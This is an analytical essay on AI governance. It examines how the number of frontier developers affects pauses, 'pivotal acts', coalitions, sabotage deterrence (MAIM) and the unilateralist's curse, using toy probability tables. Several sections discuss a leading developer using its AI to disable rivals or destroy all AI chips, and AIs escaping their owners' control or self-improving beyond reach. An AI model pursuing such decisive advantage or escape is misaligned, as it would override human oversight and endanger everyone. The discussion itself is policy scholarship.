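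The first-outsider rule suggests a threshold that moves with the frontier. A law meant to slow the leaders for six months needs to cover the developers that could catch up within six months, but it can leave out a start-up two years behind. It would have to cover Google, and probably Amazon and Meta, which Sacks's narrower definition of the frontier would leave free to continue. The law would threaten an exempt start-up only if it came close to the frontier, and by then it would be large enough to bear the burden more easily. An American law could slow Moonshot only by restricting its access to chips and to American models.

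## One leader against several rivals: decisive acts

A halt by some developers lasts only until an outsider catches up, so some writers have concluded that the leader should use its AI to stop the outsiders. Such a decisive act might rely on force, threats or lawful pressure. In each case, the leader has to stop every near-peer, keep them from recovering, and deal with any newcomers afterwards.

### How long the leader has, and how many it must stop

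The size of the lead determines how long the leader has before the runner-up develops comparable AI and can defend itself, respond in kind or attempt a decisive act of its own. The number of near-peers determines how many developers the leader must stop in that time. If every rival is nine months behind and the leader deals with them one after another, it has four and a half months for each of two rivals, a little over two months for each of four, and two weeks for each of nineteen.

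A leader that could act against all its rivals at once would have the full nine months in each case, but it could still fail to stop one. If it has a 90 per cent chance of stopping each rival, and the chances are independent, it stops them all 81 per cent of the time when there are three developers, 66 per cent when there are five and 14 per cent when there are twenty. To be 90 per cent sure of stopping them all, it would need a 95 per cent chance against each rival when there are three developers and a 99.4 per cent chance when there are twenty.

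A long lead can make up for having many rivals if it gives the leader time to try again against those it failed to stop. The table shows the chance of stopping every rival this way when each attempt has a 90 per cent chance of success.

| Developers | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 66% | 96% | 99.6% |
| 20 | 14% | 83% | 98% |

This estimate is optimistic, because a failed attempt warns the rival. If a second attempt works only half the time, the figure for twenty developers falls from 83 per cent to 38.

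A government without comparable AI can also respond to a decisive act with weapons it already has. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. They report that some analysts fear advanced AI could find an opponent's submarines and mobile launchers or build a leak-proof missile defence, while the political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If Fearon is right, a single rival backed by a nuclear-armed government can block a decisive act, however long the lead.

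Bostrom's *Superintelligence* discusses the period from 1945 to 1949, when the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. The United States could have threatened to destroy any other country's nuclear programme, but it did not press its advantage. Bostrom thought an AI with a similar advantage would be more likely to use it, because risk aversion and internal disagreement hold human governments back. Even with this advantage, the number of rivals would have mattered. Britain, France and China had all tested bombs by the end of 1964, so the United States would have had to go on stopping newcomers for decades.

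### When many rivals depend on one supplier

Rivals that buy from the same chip maker, rent from the same cloud company or answer to the same government are not independent. The leader's chance of stopping them all therefore depends on how many separate dependencies they have. If all nineteen depend on one supplier, and the leader has a 90 per cent chance of getting that supplier to cut them off, it has a 90 per cent chance of stopping them all, the same as for a single rival. If fifteen depend on that supplier and four have separate sources, and the leader has the same 90 per cent chance with each source, its chance of stopping them all is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59 per cent.

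Shared dependence also makes failure worse. Against nineteen independent rivals, the leader fails to stop about two on average and almost never misses them all. If it instead targets one supplier they all depend on and the attempt fails, all nineteen continue.

The AI industry has several such bottlenecks, including the one firm that does most of the advanced packaging for AI chips. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, calls chips a convenient point of control because training needs many of them, they are easy to count and few companies make them. It adds that better algorithms may reduce the number of chips needed, and that countries may eventually build their own supply chains. Either change would leave rivals with separate dependencies instead of a shared one.

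Cutting off supplies is also slow, because rivals keep the chips they already have. A leader with a one-month lead gains little from a measure that takes a year to have an effect, even if it would reach all nineteen rivals. Control over a shared supplier therefore lets a leader deal with many rivals at once only if its lead is long.

Governments can act faster than companies. The American and Chinese governments could each order every developer in their country to stop, while a company could not give such an order and might have to obey one. All ten developers in the late-2026 table are in one of these two countries, so if the American government acted as the leader, it would face one foreign rival instead of the nine rivals that a leading company faces.

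### When the rivals combine

Rivals that see a decisive act coming may join forces. If their resources add, the leader needs more than all of them combined. With equal-sized rivals, that means more than 2, 4 or 19 times the resources of each rival when there are three, five or twenty developers, including the leader. In every case, the leader needs more than half of the total.

The United States already has more than half of the world's AI compute, about 72 per cent since 2022, but several American developers share it. If the leading developer had a quarter of the American total, it would control about 18 per cent of the world's compute and could face a coalition with the other 82 per cent.

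Political scientists study when such coalitions protect their members in *balance-of-power theory*. In *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems* (1986), Emerson Niou and Peter Ordeshook model a system in which states can combine to take one another's resources, and any coalition with more than half of the total wins. Suppose three states hold 40, 35 and 25 per cent. The two strongest could eliminate the weakest and split its share equally. The strongest would then have 52.5 per cent and could eliminate its partner. The partner can foresee this and refuses, so the weakest state survives.

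In their model, a state is safe if at least one winning coalition would lose its majority without it. With shares of 45, 25, 20, 6 and 4 per cent, the state with 6 per cent is safe because the second and third states, which together hold 45 per cent, need it to form a majority. No winning coalition needs the state with 4 per cent, so the others can divide it up. In *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power*, also from 1986, R. Harrison Wagner found that systems of two to five states can be stable and that three is the most stable number.

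A threatened state in Niou and Ordeshook's model can also give resources to the strongest state until that state has exactly half. Stopping the strongest then becomes a weakest-link outcome, because the other states can match it only if they all stay together, so none of them can let another fall.

The usual reply is that members of a large coalition leave the work to each other. The next table shows the chance that enough rivals join the coalition to match the leader's resources, if each decides independently. It assumes that the leader has either 40 or 50 per cent of all resources and that the rivals share the rest equally.

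| Developers | Rivals needed if the leader has 40% | Chance, if each is 90% likely to join | Chance, if each is 60% likely to join | Chance if the leader has 50% and each is 90% likely to join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 of 2 | 81% | 36% | 81% |
| 5 | 3 of 4 | 95% | 48% | 66% |
| 20 | 13 of 19 | 99.8% | 31% | 14% |

A large coalition against a leader with 40 per cent has members to spare, which helps if they are willing but also gives each a reason not to join. With twenty developers, a rival's contribution changes the result only if exactly twelve of the other eighteen rivals join, and the chance of that is never more than about 20 per cent. With five developers the maximum is 44 per cent, and with three a rival may be certain that its help is needed. If a rival gives up a quarter of what it would gain from stopping the leader by joining, it stays out when there are twenty developers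 but may join when there are three or five. Thirteen rivals could agree in advance to join, but each would prefer to be one of the six who don't.

The Second World War shows both effects. Kokotajlo guesses that by 1941 the rest of the world combined was strong enough to beat the Axis roughly 85 per cent of the time. By then, Germany had defeated Poland and France, and the United States entered the war only at the end of that year.

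### Whether resources add when AI does the research

Rivals can add their compute together, but nineteen models that are each nine months behind the leader's do not add up to one model that is level with it. This difference between compute and capability becomes important once AI does most of the work of improving AI.

Suppose a developer's research speed is proportional to its compute multiplied by its AI's productivity, which doubles at a steady rate. A rival one doubling behind does half as much research as the leader with the same chips. Two such rivals together match the leader, as do four rivals two doublings behind, or nineteen about 4.2 doublings behind. If productivity doubles every six months, two, four and nineteen rivals can match the leader from at most 6, 12 and 25 months behind, respectively. If it doubles every month, those limits are 1, 2 and 4.2 months. Going from four rivals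 to nineteen therefore offsets only a little over two more doublings of lag. The calculation also overstates the rivals' combined research, because nineteen teams would duplicate some of one another's work.

Kokotajlo's 2019 essay argued that a slow takeoff could still give one project a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense. He reasoned that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have defeated the whole world as it was thirty years earlier. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 3 to 0.3 years would be worth as much as a thirty-year lead was in the past. He put the chance of some project gaining the ability to dominate at 30 per cent or more.

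In Kokotajlo's model, a project can lead without innovating faster than everyone else combined, which Hanson's objection to Bostrom had assumed it must do. Each project can use all published ideas as well as its own secret ones, so the project with the most secret ideas is ahead of every rival, even though the others together discover more. Kokotajlo answered the objection that rivals would form a coalition by arguing that sharing AI research is harder than organising a trade embargo, because it depends on a few gifted people talking face to face. He also noted that a successful coalition is in effect another project, which could gain a decisive advantage itself.

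In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he later withdrew the central argument because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the leader has 100 secret ideas and its rival has 10. If the rival finds 30 ideas a year, it is three years behind. If everyone becomes ten times faster and the gap is still 90 ideas, the rival is only 0.3 years behind, but a decisive advantage at that speed would require a three-year lead. To keep its lead in time, the leader has to widen its gap in ideas as fast as progress speeds up. This can happen if its discoveries come from its own secret work, but not if most come from published work that speeds up its rivals too.

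The number of developers affects how much of the total progress any one of them makes. Kokotajlo thinks a company that did 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough for a decisive advantage. If equal developers did all the research, three would each do a third, which would be just enough, while five would each do 20 per cent and twenty would each do 5 per cent. But a leader with 30 per cent meets his condition whether two rivals or nineteen share the rest.

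Paul Christiano agreed with Kokotajlo that a major country could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but not that a company could. Kokotajlo answered that a company might instead gain control of its own government, for example through AI-assisted lobbying. Then the company would need to win over only one government, which could use the law against the company's domestic rivals, however many there were.

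### The argument over planning a pivotal act

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI safety researcher who co-founded MIRI, argues that the number of developers makes drastic action necessary. A *pivotal act* is a single large action that moves humanity from a dangerous path to a safe one. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, an essay by the researcher Andrew Critch, quotes Yudkowsky's reasoning at length. Yudkowsky argues that if a safe developer stops one rival from destroying the world in six months, another may do it a year later. In his words, "There are no pivotal weak acts," because an AI able to prevent every such project would be too powerful to be harmless through weakness alone.

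His example of an act on the right scale was to destroy all the specialised chips in the world that AI needs. The leader would not have to stop nineteen rivals separately, because they all depend on those chips. Destroying them would also harm every other user of the chips and violate the borders of every country that has them.

Critch agrees that if the world lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an AI that causes human extinction, but not that the leading developer should therefore plan to shut them down. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), he argues that the plan does harm before anyone carries it out. Rivals learn of it, partly through staff who change jobs, and begin to fear for their property and safety, so they race harder and take more risks. The developer also has to hire people willing to attack others, and these people may come to distrust their colleagues.

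A plan to shut down the losers makes losing worse, which raises enmity. The race model gives a rough idea of how the effect on risk depends on the number of developers. Suppose μ = 1 and no developer knows any capability, including its own. If enmity rises from 0.25 to 0.5, the chance of disaster goes from 0 to 33 per cent with three developers, from 20 to 60 per cent with five, and from 80 to 90 per cent with twenty. Of these cases, the plan adds the most risk with five developers. It adds less with twenty because they would already be taking few precautions.

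Critch proposes a *pivotal process* instead, in which many states and companies each carry out part of the change. Before building very powerful AI, a developer could show outsiders surprising capabilities to persuade them to regulate. He accepts that the world should have emergency ways to shut down an out-of-control AI, but does not want AI developers to plan them. One commenter replied that "humanity should do X" is not a plan. People who favour a pivotal act usually do so because they expect that governments and the United Nations will not care in time, so the disagreement is largely about how easily governments can be persuaded.

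Yudkowsky objected in a comment that Critch's example, a worldwide network that disables any equipment running a rogue AI, would be just as frightening if Critch spelled it out. Someone would have to monitor every computer and deal with countries that refused. The number of developers is a problem for a pivotal process too, because any country that stayed out could shelter one. But the process needs consent from governments rather than from each developer, and in late 2026 the ten leading developers were in only two countries.

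### Deterring a leader with the threat of sabotage

The followers may also try to stop the leader. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that states would sabotage any rival AI project that seemed about to give its owner dominance or escape its owner's control. They called this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, and argued that the expectation of sabotage would deter states from trying to gain dominance through AI.

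A decisive act has to succeed against every rival, so a single rival that is able and willing to act can be enough to deter the leader. If each rival independently has a 50 per cent chance of stopping the leader, the chance that at least one does is 75 per cent with two rivals, 94 per cent with four and almost 100 per cent with nineteen.

Free riding weakens this advantage. Suppose one act of sabotage is enough, and each rival gains four times as much from stopping the leader as it loses by carrying out the sabotage. Each rival would rather leave it to another. In this game, which the sociologist Andreas Diekmann called the volunteer's dilemma, each rival acts just often enough that the chance of no other rival acting is one quarter, the loss divided by the gain. If the others acted any less often, it would be better off always acting. Each rival therefore acts 75 per cent of the time when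 there are two rivals, but only 7 per cent of the time when there are nineteen. The last column of the table adds false alarms. It assumes that every party watches every other, and that each has a 1 per cent chance a year of attacking any given rival by mistake.

| Parties | Chance that somebody stops a real bid, if each tries independently | Chance, if each would rather leave it to another | Chance of a mistaken attack in a year |
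|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 94% | 6% |
| 5 | 94% | 84% | 18% |
| 20 | Nearly 100% | 77% | 98% |

The parties in MAIM are states. The leader has more to fear when more states are watching it, but a state with more developers is harder for its rivals to stop. Six of the ten developers in the late-2026 table are American. If China had a 90 per cent chance of disabling each one, it would disable all six 53 per cent of the time. With the same chance against each of the four Chinese developers, the United States would disable them all 66 per cent of the time. A state that trains no advanced models can also be a party. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) suggests that Russia might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models.

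Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for RAND, doubts that the threat is credible. He writes that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Each would watch the other for a danger point that nobody can define, so a misreading could start a war. More developers make both problems worse by adding targets and giving each side more projects to misjudge. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that data centres are too large and hot to hide easily, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. The number of developers matters less if they all depend on those chips, because blocking the supply would affect them all.

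Other critics say that the threat would not deter states. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Iskander Rehman and colleagues argue that a state loses its AI programme whether it gives in or is attacked, so it may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can still push a state towards less alarming methods or make it spend resources on protection. A state with several strong developers would have even less to fear, because an attack on one would leave the others running.

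David Abecassis of MIRI objects that an AI that began improving itself without human help could pass beyond its rivals' reach within days or weeks, before any of them responded. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections suggest this stage will last months to years. The number of rivals hardly matters to Abecassis's objection, because a window too short for one state to respond is also too short for nineteen.

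Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that a victim of sabotage could reliably tell who was responsible. The victim can guess if there are only two states, but a saboteur is more likely to escape blame if there are five or twenty. This makes the threat of sabotage more believable, but it also raises the risk that the victim retaliates against the wrong state. Hendrycks and Khoja do not think attribution is necessary, because the risk of sabotage deters a project even if nobody knows where it would come from.

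The balance could also change as projects become better protected. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want states to avoid protecting their projects in ways that rivals would see as a serious escalation.

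Mazarr recommends nearly the reverse. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to hide, disperse and defend their own. His plan depends on superintelligence arriving in many small steps, and at different times in different fields, so that no single moment offers total control. Having many scattered developers helps his plan but hinders MAIM. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also from RAND, similarly favours resilience over winning the race or slowing it.

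### Several leaders acting together

A coalition of leading developers would improve both conditions for a decisive act. In late 2026, Anthropic alone had a lead of at most a month, with three near-peers within four months. Together with OpenAI and Google, it would have had a three-month lead over Moonshot, the only other near-peer within four months. If the chance of stopping each rival were 90 per cent, the chance of stopping every rival within four months would rise from 73 to 90 per cent.

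Forming a coalition helps less when there are many developers. If twenty developers were spaced half a month apart, a coalition of the top three would have a lead of a month and a half and would still have to stop seventeen others. Its chance of success would be 17 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for the leader alone.

The members would also have to trust one another. As in Niou and Ordeshook's three-state example, the strongest partner might be able to turn on the others once the outsiders were gone. A partner that expected this would do better to keep some outsiders in the race. Joint control over whatever the coalition used against outsiders would reduce the danger, and so would a full merger, although that would raise other problems.

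Governments may find it easier than companies to form a coalition. The United States and China together have about 82 per cent of the world's AI compute, so a coalition with most of it would need only two members. The two countries could also use their position to slow AI development instead of seizing control. According to a Lawfare podcast, *AI 2040*, by Kokotajlo and others, proposes that they delay superintelligence by being extremely open with each other about their AI research.

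A coalition of only American companies would be much more dangerous. To the Chinese government, it would look like one American project with a longer lead than any company had before. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a state to consider sabotage in that situation. Critch's warning about fear also applies, whether or not the companies intended to act against anyone.

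## More developers, more chances that one goes ahead

Developers race because each wants to win, but having many developers would be dangerous even if none of them wanted to win. Suppose several developers each have a model that could speed up medical research but could also help someone make a biological weapon. Each considers in good faith whether publishing the model's weights would do more good than harm. Most decide against it, but one concludes that the benefits are greater and publishes the weights, which nobody can then recall.

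Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, named this problem the *unilateralist's curse*. If any one member of a group can take a step that affects everybody, and each acts on its own judgement, the group takes harmful steps too often, because the member most optimistic about the step decides for everyone. For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. One grazier, Thomas Austin, thought that a few would do little harm and released them, and rabbits became a major pest.

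### How the most optimistic developer decides

In the model, a step has a true value *V*, which is negative if the step would do more harm than good. Each of *n* developers estimates *V* with a random error and goes ahead if its estimate is positive. If the step is harmful, each developer has some chance *p* of wrongly estimating *V* as positive and going ahead. When the errors are independent, all *n* hold back with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so at least one goes ahead with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

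If *p* is 0.1, the chance that three developers all hold back is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73 per cent, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 27 per cent. Bostrom and colleagues use a slightly higher individual risk. Each developer in their example has a 16 per cent chance of misjudging the step, because its true value is −1 and the developers' errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.

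| Developers | Chance that one goes ahead, if each has a 10% chance | Chance, if each has a 16% chance | Average error of the most optimistic developer (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 40% | 0.85 |
| 5 | 41% | 58% | 1.16 |
| 20 | 88% | 97% | 1.87 |

The developers in this model are not selfish or biased. As the group grows, their average estimate gets closer to the truth, but the highest estimate, which determines whether anyone goes ahead, gets further from it.

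The unilateralist's curse doesn't prevent a beneficial step that one developer can take alone, since somebody will almost certainly take it. But when a beneficial step needs everyone's consent, one party's mistake can block it. If a treaty is worth +1 and any of five parties can veto it, there is a 58 per cent chance that at least one misjudges its value and vetoes it.

The unilateralist's curse applies mainly to steps whose harm is uncertain. In their 2013 working paper *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas point out that if there is a limit to how far people can underestimate a step's harm, and the harm exceeds that limit, nobody takes the step, however large the group.

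### What a long lead changes

The lead doesn't appear in the formula because it affects only when each developer can build a dangerous model. In the two invented fields of five described at the start, the other four developers trail the leader by 1, 2, 2 and 3 months in the first field and by 9, 10, 10 and 11 months in the second. If each developer has a 10 per cent chance of releasing a dangerous model once it can build one, the chance that at least one has done so reaches 41 per cent after three months in the first field and after eleven months in the second.

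The extra months help only if somebody uses them. If the leader spends them on defences or warnings that halve each follower's chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one developer goes ahead falls to 19 per cent for three developers, 27 per cent for five and 66 per cent for twenty. Five developers are then about as dangerous as three would be if the leader had no lead to use.

The near-peer count understates this risk, because a developer two years behind also gets a chance to go ahead if no defence exists by then. If each developer has a 10 per cent chance of going ahead, the chance of at least one release is 27 per cent for the three developers at the front in late 2026 and 65 per cent for all ten in the table. Open weights add many more actors. A hundred users with a 1 per cent chance each are together about as likely to produce a release as those ten developers.

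The paper *Safety Cases* (2024) calls the formula naive when applied to many AI systems under one developer, because the developer can react to a failed attempt. Rival developers might also react to each other's failures. Suppose each developer has a 10 per cent chance of going ahead, and that going ahead causes a disaster half the time and an obvious near miss otherwise. If everybody ignores near misses, the chance of disaster is 14 per cent for three developers, 23 per cent for five and 64 per cent for twenty. If the first near miss stops everyone else, the chances are 14, 20 and 44 per cent. Near misses can only stop others if developers reach the dangerous level one at a time, so a field spread over many months is safer than one in which all arrive together.

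### Ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, under which each member of a group becomes less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the group's bias toward acting. The simplest way to follow it is to share evidence and reasoning. But people can still disagree after hearing the same facts, and the evidence may be dangerous to share.

A developer that can't consult the others can still take their decisions into account. Its own decision changes the outcome only if everyone else holds back, so it should ask how good the step would be in that case. Bidders at auctions reason similarly when they bid less than they think an item is worth. In Bostrom and colleagues' example, where true values vary as much as the errors in developers' estimates, each of two developers should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if its estimate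 is above 1.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, works out what rational developers would do. It assumes that half of all possible steps are harmful and that each developer's evidence is correct 75 per cent of the time. If the other developers are holding back because their evidence is unfavourable, a developer with favourable evidence has probably been misled. But if every developer always held back for this reason, their holding back would reveal nothing about their evidence, and each should trust its own again. In the stable solution, each developer acts on favourable evidence only some of the time, about 15 per cent in a group of fifteen.

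The essay's formulas give the following chances that a harmful step goes ahead.

| Developers | Each follows its own evidence | Each allows for the others | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 58% | 44% | 16% |
| 5 | 76% | 43% | 10% |
| 20 | 99.7% | 43% | 0.4% |

If developers are rational, their number matters much less, but they still make many mistakes. They also miss more opportunities as their number grows. The chance that nobody takes a beneficial step is 11 per cent with three developers and 18 per cent with twenty. The essay cites research that found firms bid very rationally in federal auctions, but a bidder can learn from many auctions, while a developer may face a decision like this only once.

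Voting works much better than letting each member decide alone. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that members keep their own opinions but let the group decide what to do. Even letting the tallest member decide would remove the group's bias toward going ahead, because only one person's judgment would count. More practical rules are to follow existing laws, to hold a majority vote, or, if no vote is possible, to act only if a majority would probably approve. American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they agreed to stop recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference produced guidelines in February 1975.

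Deciding who should vote is hard. A vote among only capable developers leans towards going ahead, because it leaves out organisations that thought advanced AI too dangerous to build. It may also be unfair to include a developer that intends to ignore the result. National law doesn't solve the problem either, because the country that views the step most favourably can still allow it.

A broader objection is that people acting alone have often done good. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access presumably thought leaking them was wrong. Bostrom and colleagues accept that it is unclear whether conformity would have improved history, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds its case against them on this concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes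 better than the failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse was a useful corrective.

Stuart Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, adds that institutions often manage the problem already. A chemist can safely send a doubtful drug candidate on for further testing because later trials will catch most dangers. He thinks the curse matters most for rare but extreme harms, under-regulated fields and new technologies, and that future AI falls into all three categories. The historical objection is therefore strongest for steps that others can check and reverse, and weakest for releasing a dangerous model's weights.

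### When developers make the same mistakes

The calculations above assume that developers make independent errors. But developers share staff and research, and those who use the same test could all miss the same danger.

AI models themselves make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions with known answers. The correlation between their errors was 0.74 to 0.82, so they were usually wrong about the same questions in the same direction. The paper suggests overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar designs as possible causes.

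If each developer had a 10 per cent chance of going ahead and their judgements had a correlation of 0.75, the chance that at least one went ahead would be 18 per cent with three developers, 23 per cent with five and 35 per cent with twenty. The chance with twenty would be about the same as with four independent developers. At a correlation of 0.5, the chance with twenty would be 52 per cent, about the same as with seven independent developers.

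This is only a rough guide, because the people who decide on a release face different investors, laws and incentives, and the models don't. The measured correlation also depends on the baseline. Most models get hard questions wrong, so some agreement is unsurprising, and *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) finds that conclusions can change drastically with assumptions about the questions and the choice of models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a narrower measure, how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Shared errors will affect developers more directly if they rely on AI to judge whether their own models are safe.

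Correlation also makes voting less useful, because developers are less likely to make a mistake alone and more likely to all make it together. If three developers each have a 10 per cent chance of error, a majority is wrong about 3 per cent of the time when their errors are independent and about 8 per cent when the correlation is 0.75. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes a similar result by Kleinberg and Raghavan. A scoring rule shared by many decision-makers may look best to each of them, yet its correlated failures can leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would.

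### More draws from the urn, or more chances of a solution

In a comment on Forethought's note about merging the Western AGI projects, Aaron Scher argued that having more projects is dangerous even if nobody misjudges anything. Scher compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn of aligned and misaligned AIs. More projects mean more draws, and a single misaligned AI could be catastrophic. This differs from the unilateralist's curse, in which developers misjudge the same step, because each project builds a different AI and runs its own risk of, say, 5 per cent. Scher applied the same arithmetic to theft. If a spy has a 50 per cent chance of stealing from a single project but only a 33 per cent chance with each of three, the chance of at least one theft rises to 70 per cent with three.

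His argument depends on attack being easier than defence. He expects superintelligent AI to produce a century of technological progress in five years, including many lethal technologies, and expects aligned AIs to fail to defend against at least one of them. If so, a three-month lead for an aligned AI would help little, because a misaligned one could still cause a catastrophe when it arrived.

Forethought's side answered that more projects also mean more attempts at alignment, and that going from one project to two or three might not be harmful on balance. One responsible laboratory could change the outcome for everyone by finding and sharing an alignment method that works for much more capable models. It could also publish experiments showing that standard training produces AIs that seek power, or develop safety practices that are practical enough for its competitors to copy. Scher estimated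 that these achievements, if they happened, would have about a 75, 30 and 20 per cent chance respectively of meaningfully changing the risk.

Scher doubted that companies would give valuable methods to competitors, and thought evidence of danger might work only by leading a government to take control. His opponent replied that a laboratory could keep its method secret and still use its aligned AI to test other developers' models. It might also win customers by proving that its own AI was safe. Scher expected that fewer than 500 people could check such a proof, although others could rely on their judgement, as they do with expert regulators. The exchange left him more optimistic about the value of experimental evidence. His opponent thought one success would matter more for the next few years, but one failure might matter more once AI could design weapons that could end the world.

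To see when each side is right, suppose that projects take turns, and each has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster, a 20 per cent chance of finding a solution and a 75 per cent chance of doing neither.

| Projects | Chance of disaster, if a solution protects nobody else | Chance of disaster, if the first solution protects everyone | Chance that a solution comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 12% | 46% |
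| 5 | 23% | 15% | 61% |
| 20 | 64% | 20% | 80% |

If one project's solution doesn't protect against another's failure, a single failure is enough to cause disaster, so every extra project adds risk, as Scher argues. If the first solution or disaster decides the outcome for everyone, extra projects still add some risk, but the total never exceeds 20 per cent, because one in five of these deciding events is a disaster. In that case, fewer projects are better if the world would be safe without either event, but more projects reduce the overall risk if the world would otherwise face more than a 20 per cent chance of disaster later.

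Forethought's side has the better argument as long as failures can be repaired and findings spread quickly. A single lab can produce evidence of danger, and an experiment that finds nothing does little harm. An alignment method is a harder case because it protects everyone only if every developer adopts it or aligned AIs can defend against misaligned ones. With twenty developers, universal adoption is as hard as a universal halt. Scher has the better argument once a single misaligned AI can do irreparable harm, unless a solution is already in use everywhere.

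A long lead gives the leader time to find a solution and persuade others to use it before the next developer reaches the dangerous level. With a lead of one month, even a solution the leader finds may come too late. Shared methods also make a solution less likely, since twenty laboratories trying the same approach may all fail for the same reason. A newcomer with a different approach would raise the chance of success more than another imitator would, but it could also make mistakes that the others would have avoided.

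## Whether to reduce the number of developers

If every additional developer makes a halt harder to arrange and adds another chance of disaster, governments may want fewer developers. The number of developers already changes without any policy, because companies run out of money, buy one another and lose staff who start rivals.

### How the number changes

By Forethought's rough test, two projects can survive if the revenue from AGI is more than double the cost of building it, since each could cover its costs with half the revenue. By the same test, revenue of 100 supports three equal developers if each spends up to 33, five if each spends 20, and twenty if each spends 5. Rising costs therefore reduce the number of developers only if they grow faster than revenue. The actual number can be higher than the test implies, because followers save money by copying the leader, and Google, Amazon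 and Meta can pay for AI out of their other businesses.

Some mergers and takeovers leave the number of developers unchanged. Google merged its AI laboratories Google Brain and DeepMind in April 2023, but it already owned both. SpaceX, which had trained no frontier models of its own, bought xAI in February 2026. Larger companies have removed competitors more effectively by hiring their people. Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection in March 2024, and Amazon hired the chief executive and many employees of Adept that June. Neither start-up kept competing to build the best models. Part-ownership is harder to classify. Microsoft owns roughly 27 per cent of OpenAI, according to *The “Safety” Cartel*, a newsletter article on competition law, and Amazon and Google's parent company both hold stakes in Anthropic.

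The number of developers grows when staff leave to start new ones. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and others started Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 and Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. Anthropic leads the ten developers in the late-2026 table, which does not include the other two.

Open-weight releases let newcomers skip the expensive early stage of training. When DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025, it also published smaller models it had made by training Alibaba's and Meta's open models on R1's output. A newcomer that starts this way usually begins some months behind the leader, so it more often counts as close behind if the definition allows a longer lag. Governments can enter too. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a fully open model, in September 2025, though it was well behind the frontier.

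A state takeover could cut the number faster than anything else, but none of the ten developers in the table is a state project. The American government moved away from state control in 2026, rejecting sweeping federal legislation in favour of what President Trump called "tremendous self-policing", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). A government can also take control without merging the companies. One commenter on Forethought's note expects federal officials to insist on a say in important decisions, backed by emergency powers, while the companies stay separate. Several developers would then remain, but there would be only one decision-maker on the questions the government cared about.

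### One Western project or several

In Forethought's note on a single Western project, Davidson and Hadshar define centralising as merging all the Western AGI projects or shutting down all but the leading one, so that only one project does pretraining. By "Western" they mostly mean American. Rules that require approval for new training runs don't count, because several companies would still control their own models.

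A single project would have no Western competitors to race. Davidson and Hadshar expect a smaller benefit than this suggests, because teams inside one project can race each other and regulation could restrain separate companies. Competition also gives companies reasons to look for faults in rivals' systems, to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and to build safer products if customers can tell the difference.

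The effect on racing with China is less clear. Pooling American compute in a single project might lengthen the lead enough for the United States to slow down at the most dangerous stage without losing it. But China might centralise too, perhaps more efficiently. A single project might also be more bureaucratic and less inventive, and China might try to hold it back, for example by blockading Taiwan. If the government had justified the merger as a way to beat China, it would also find it politically harder to pause, however long the lead.

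A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, and government help in protecting them. It would also be a more valuable target, so attacks might come earlier and from more capable spies. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that a merged project with 1,000 staff could be easier to penetrate than three companies with 100 each. They think centralising would do more to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which has the skill and motive to keep trying.

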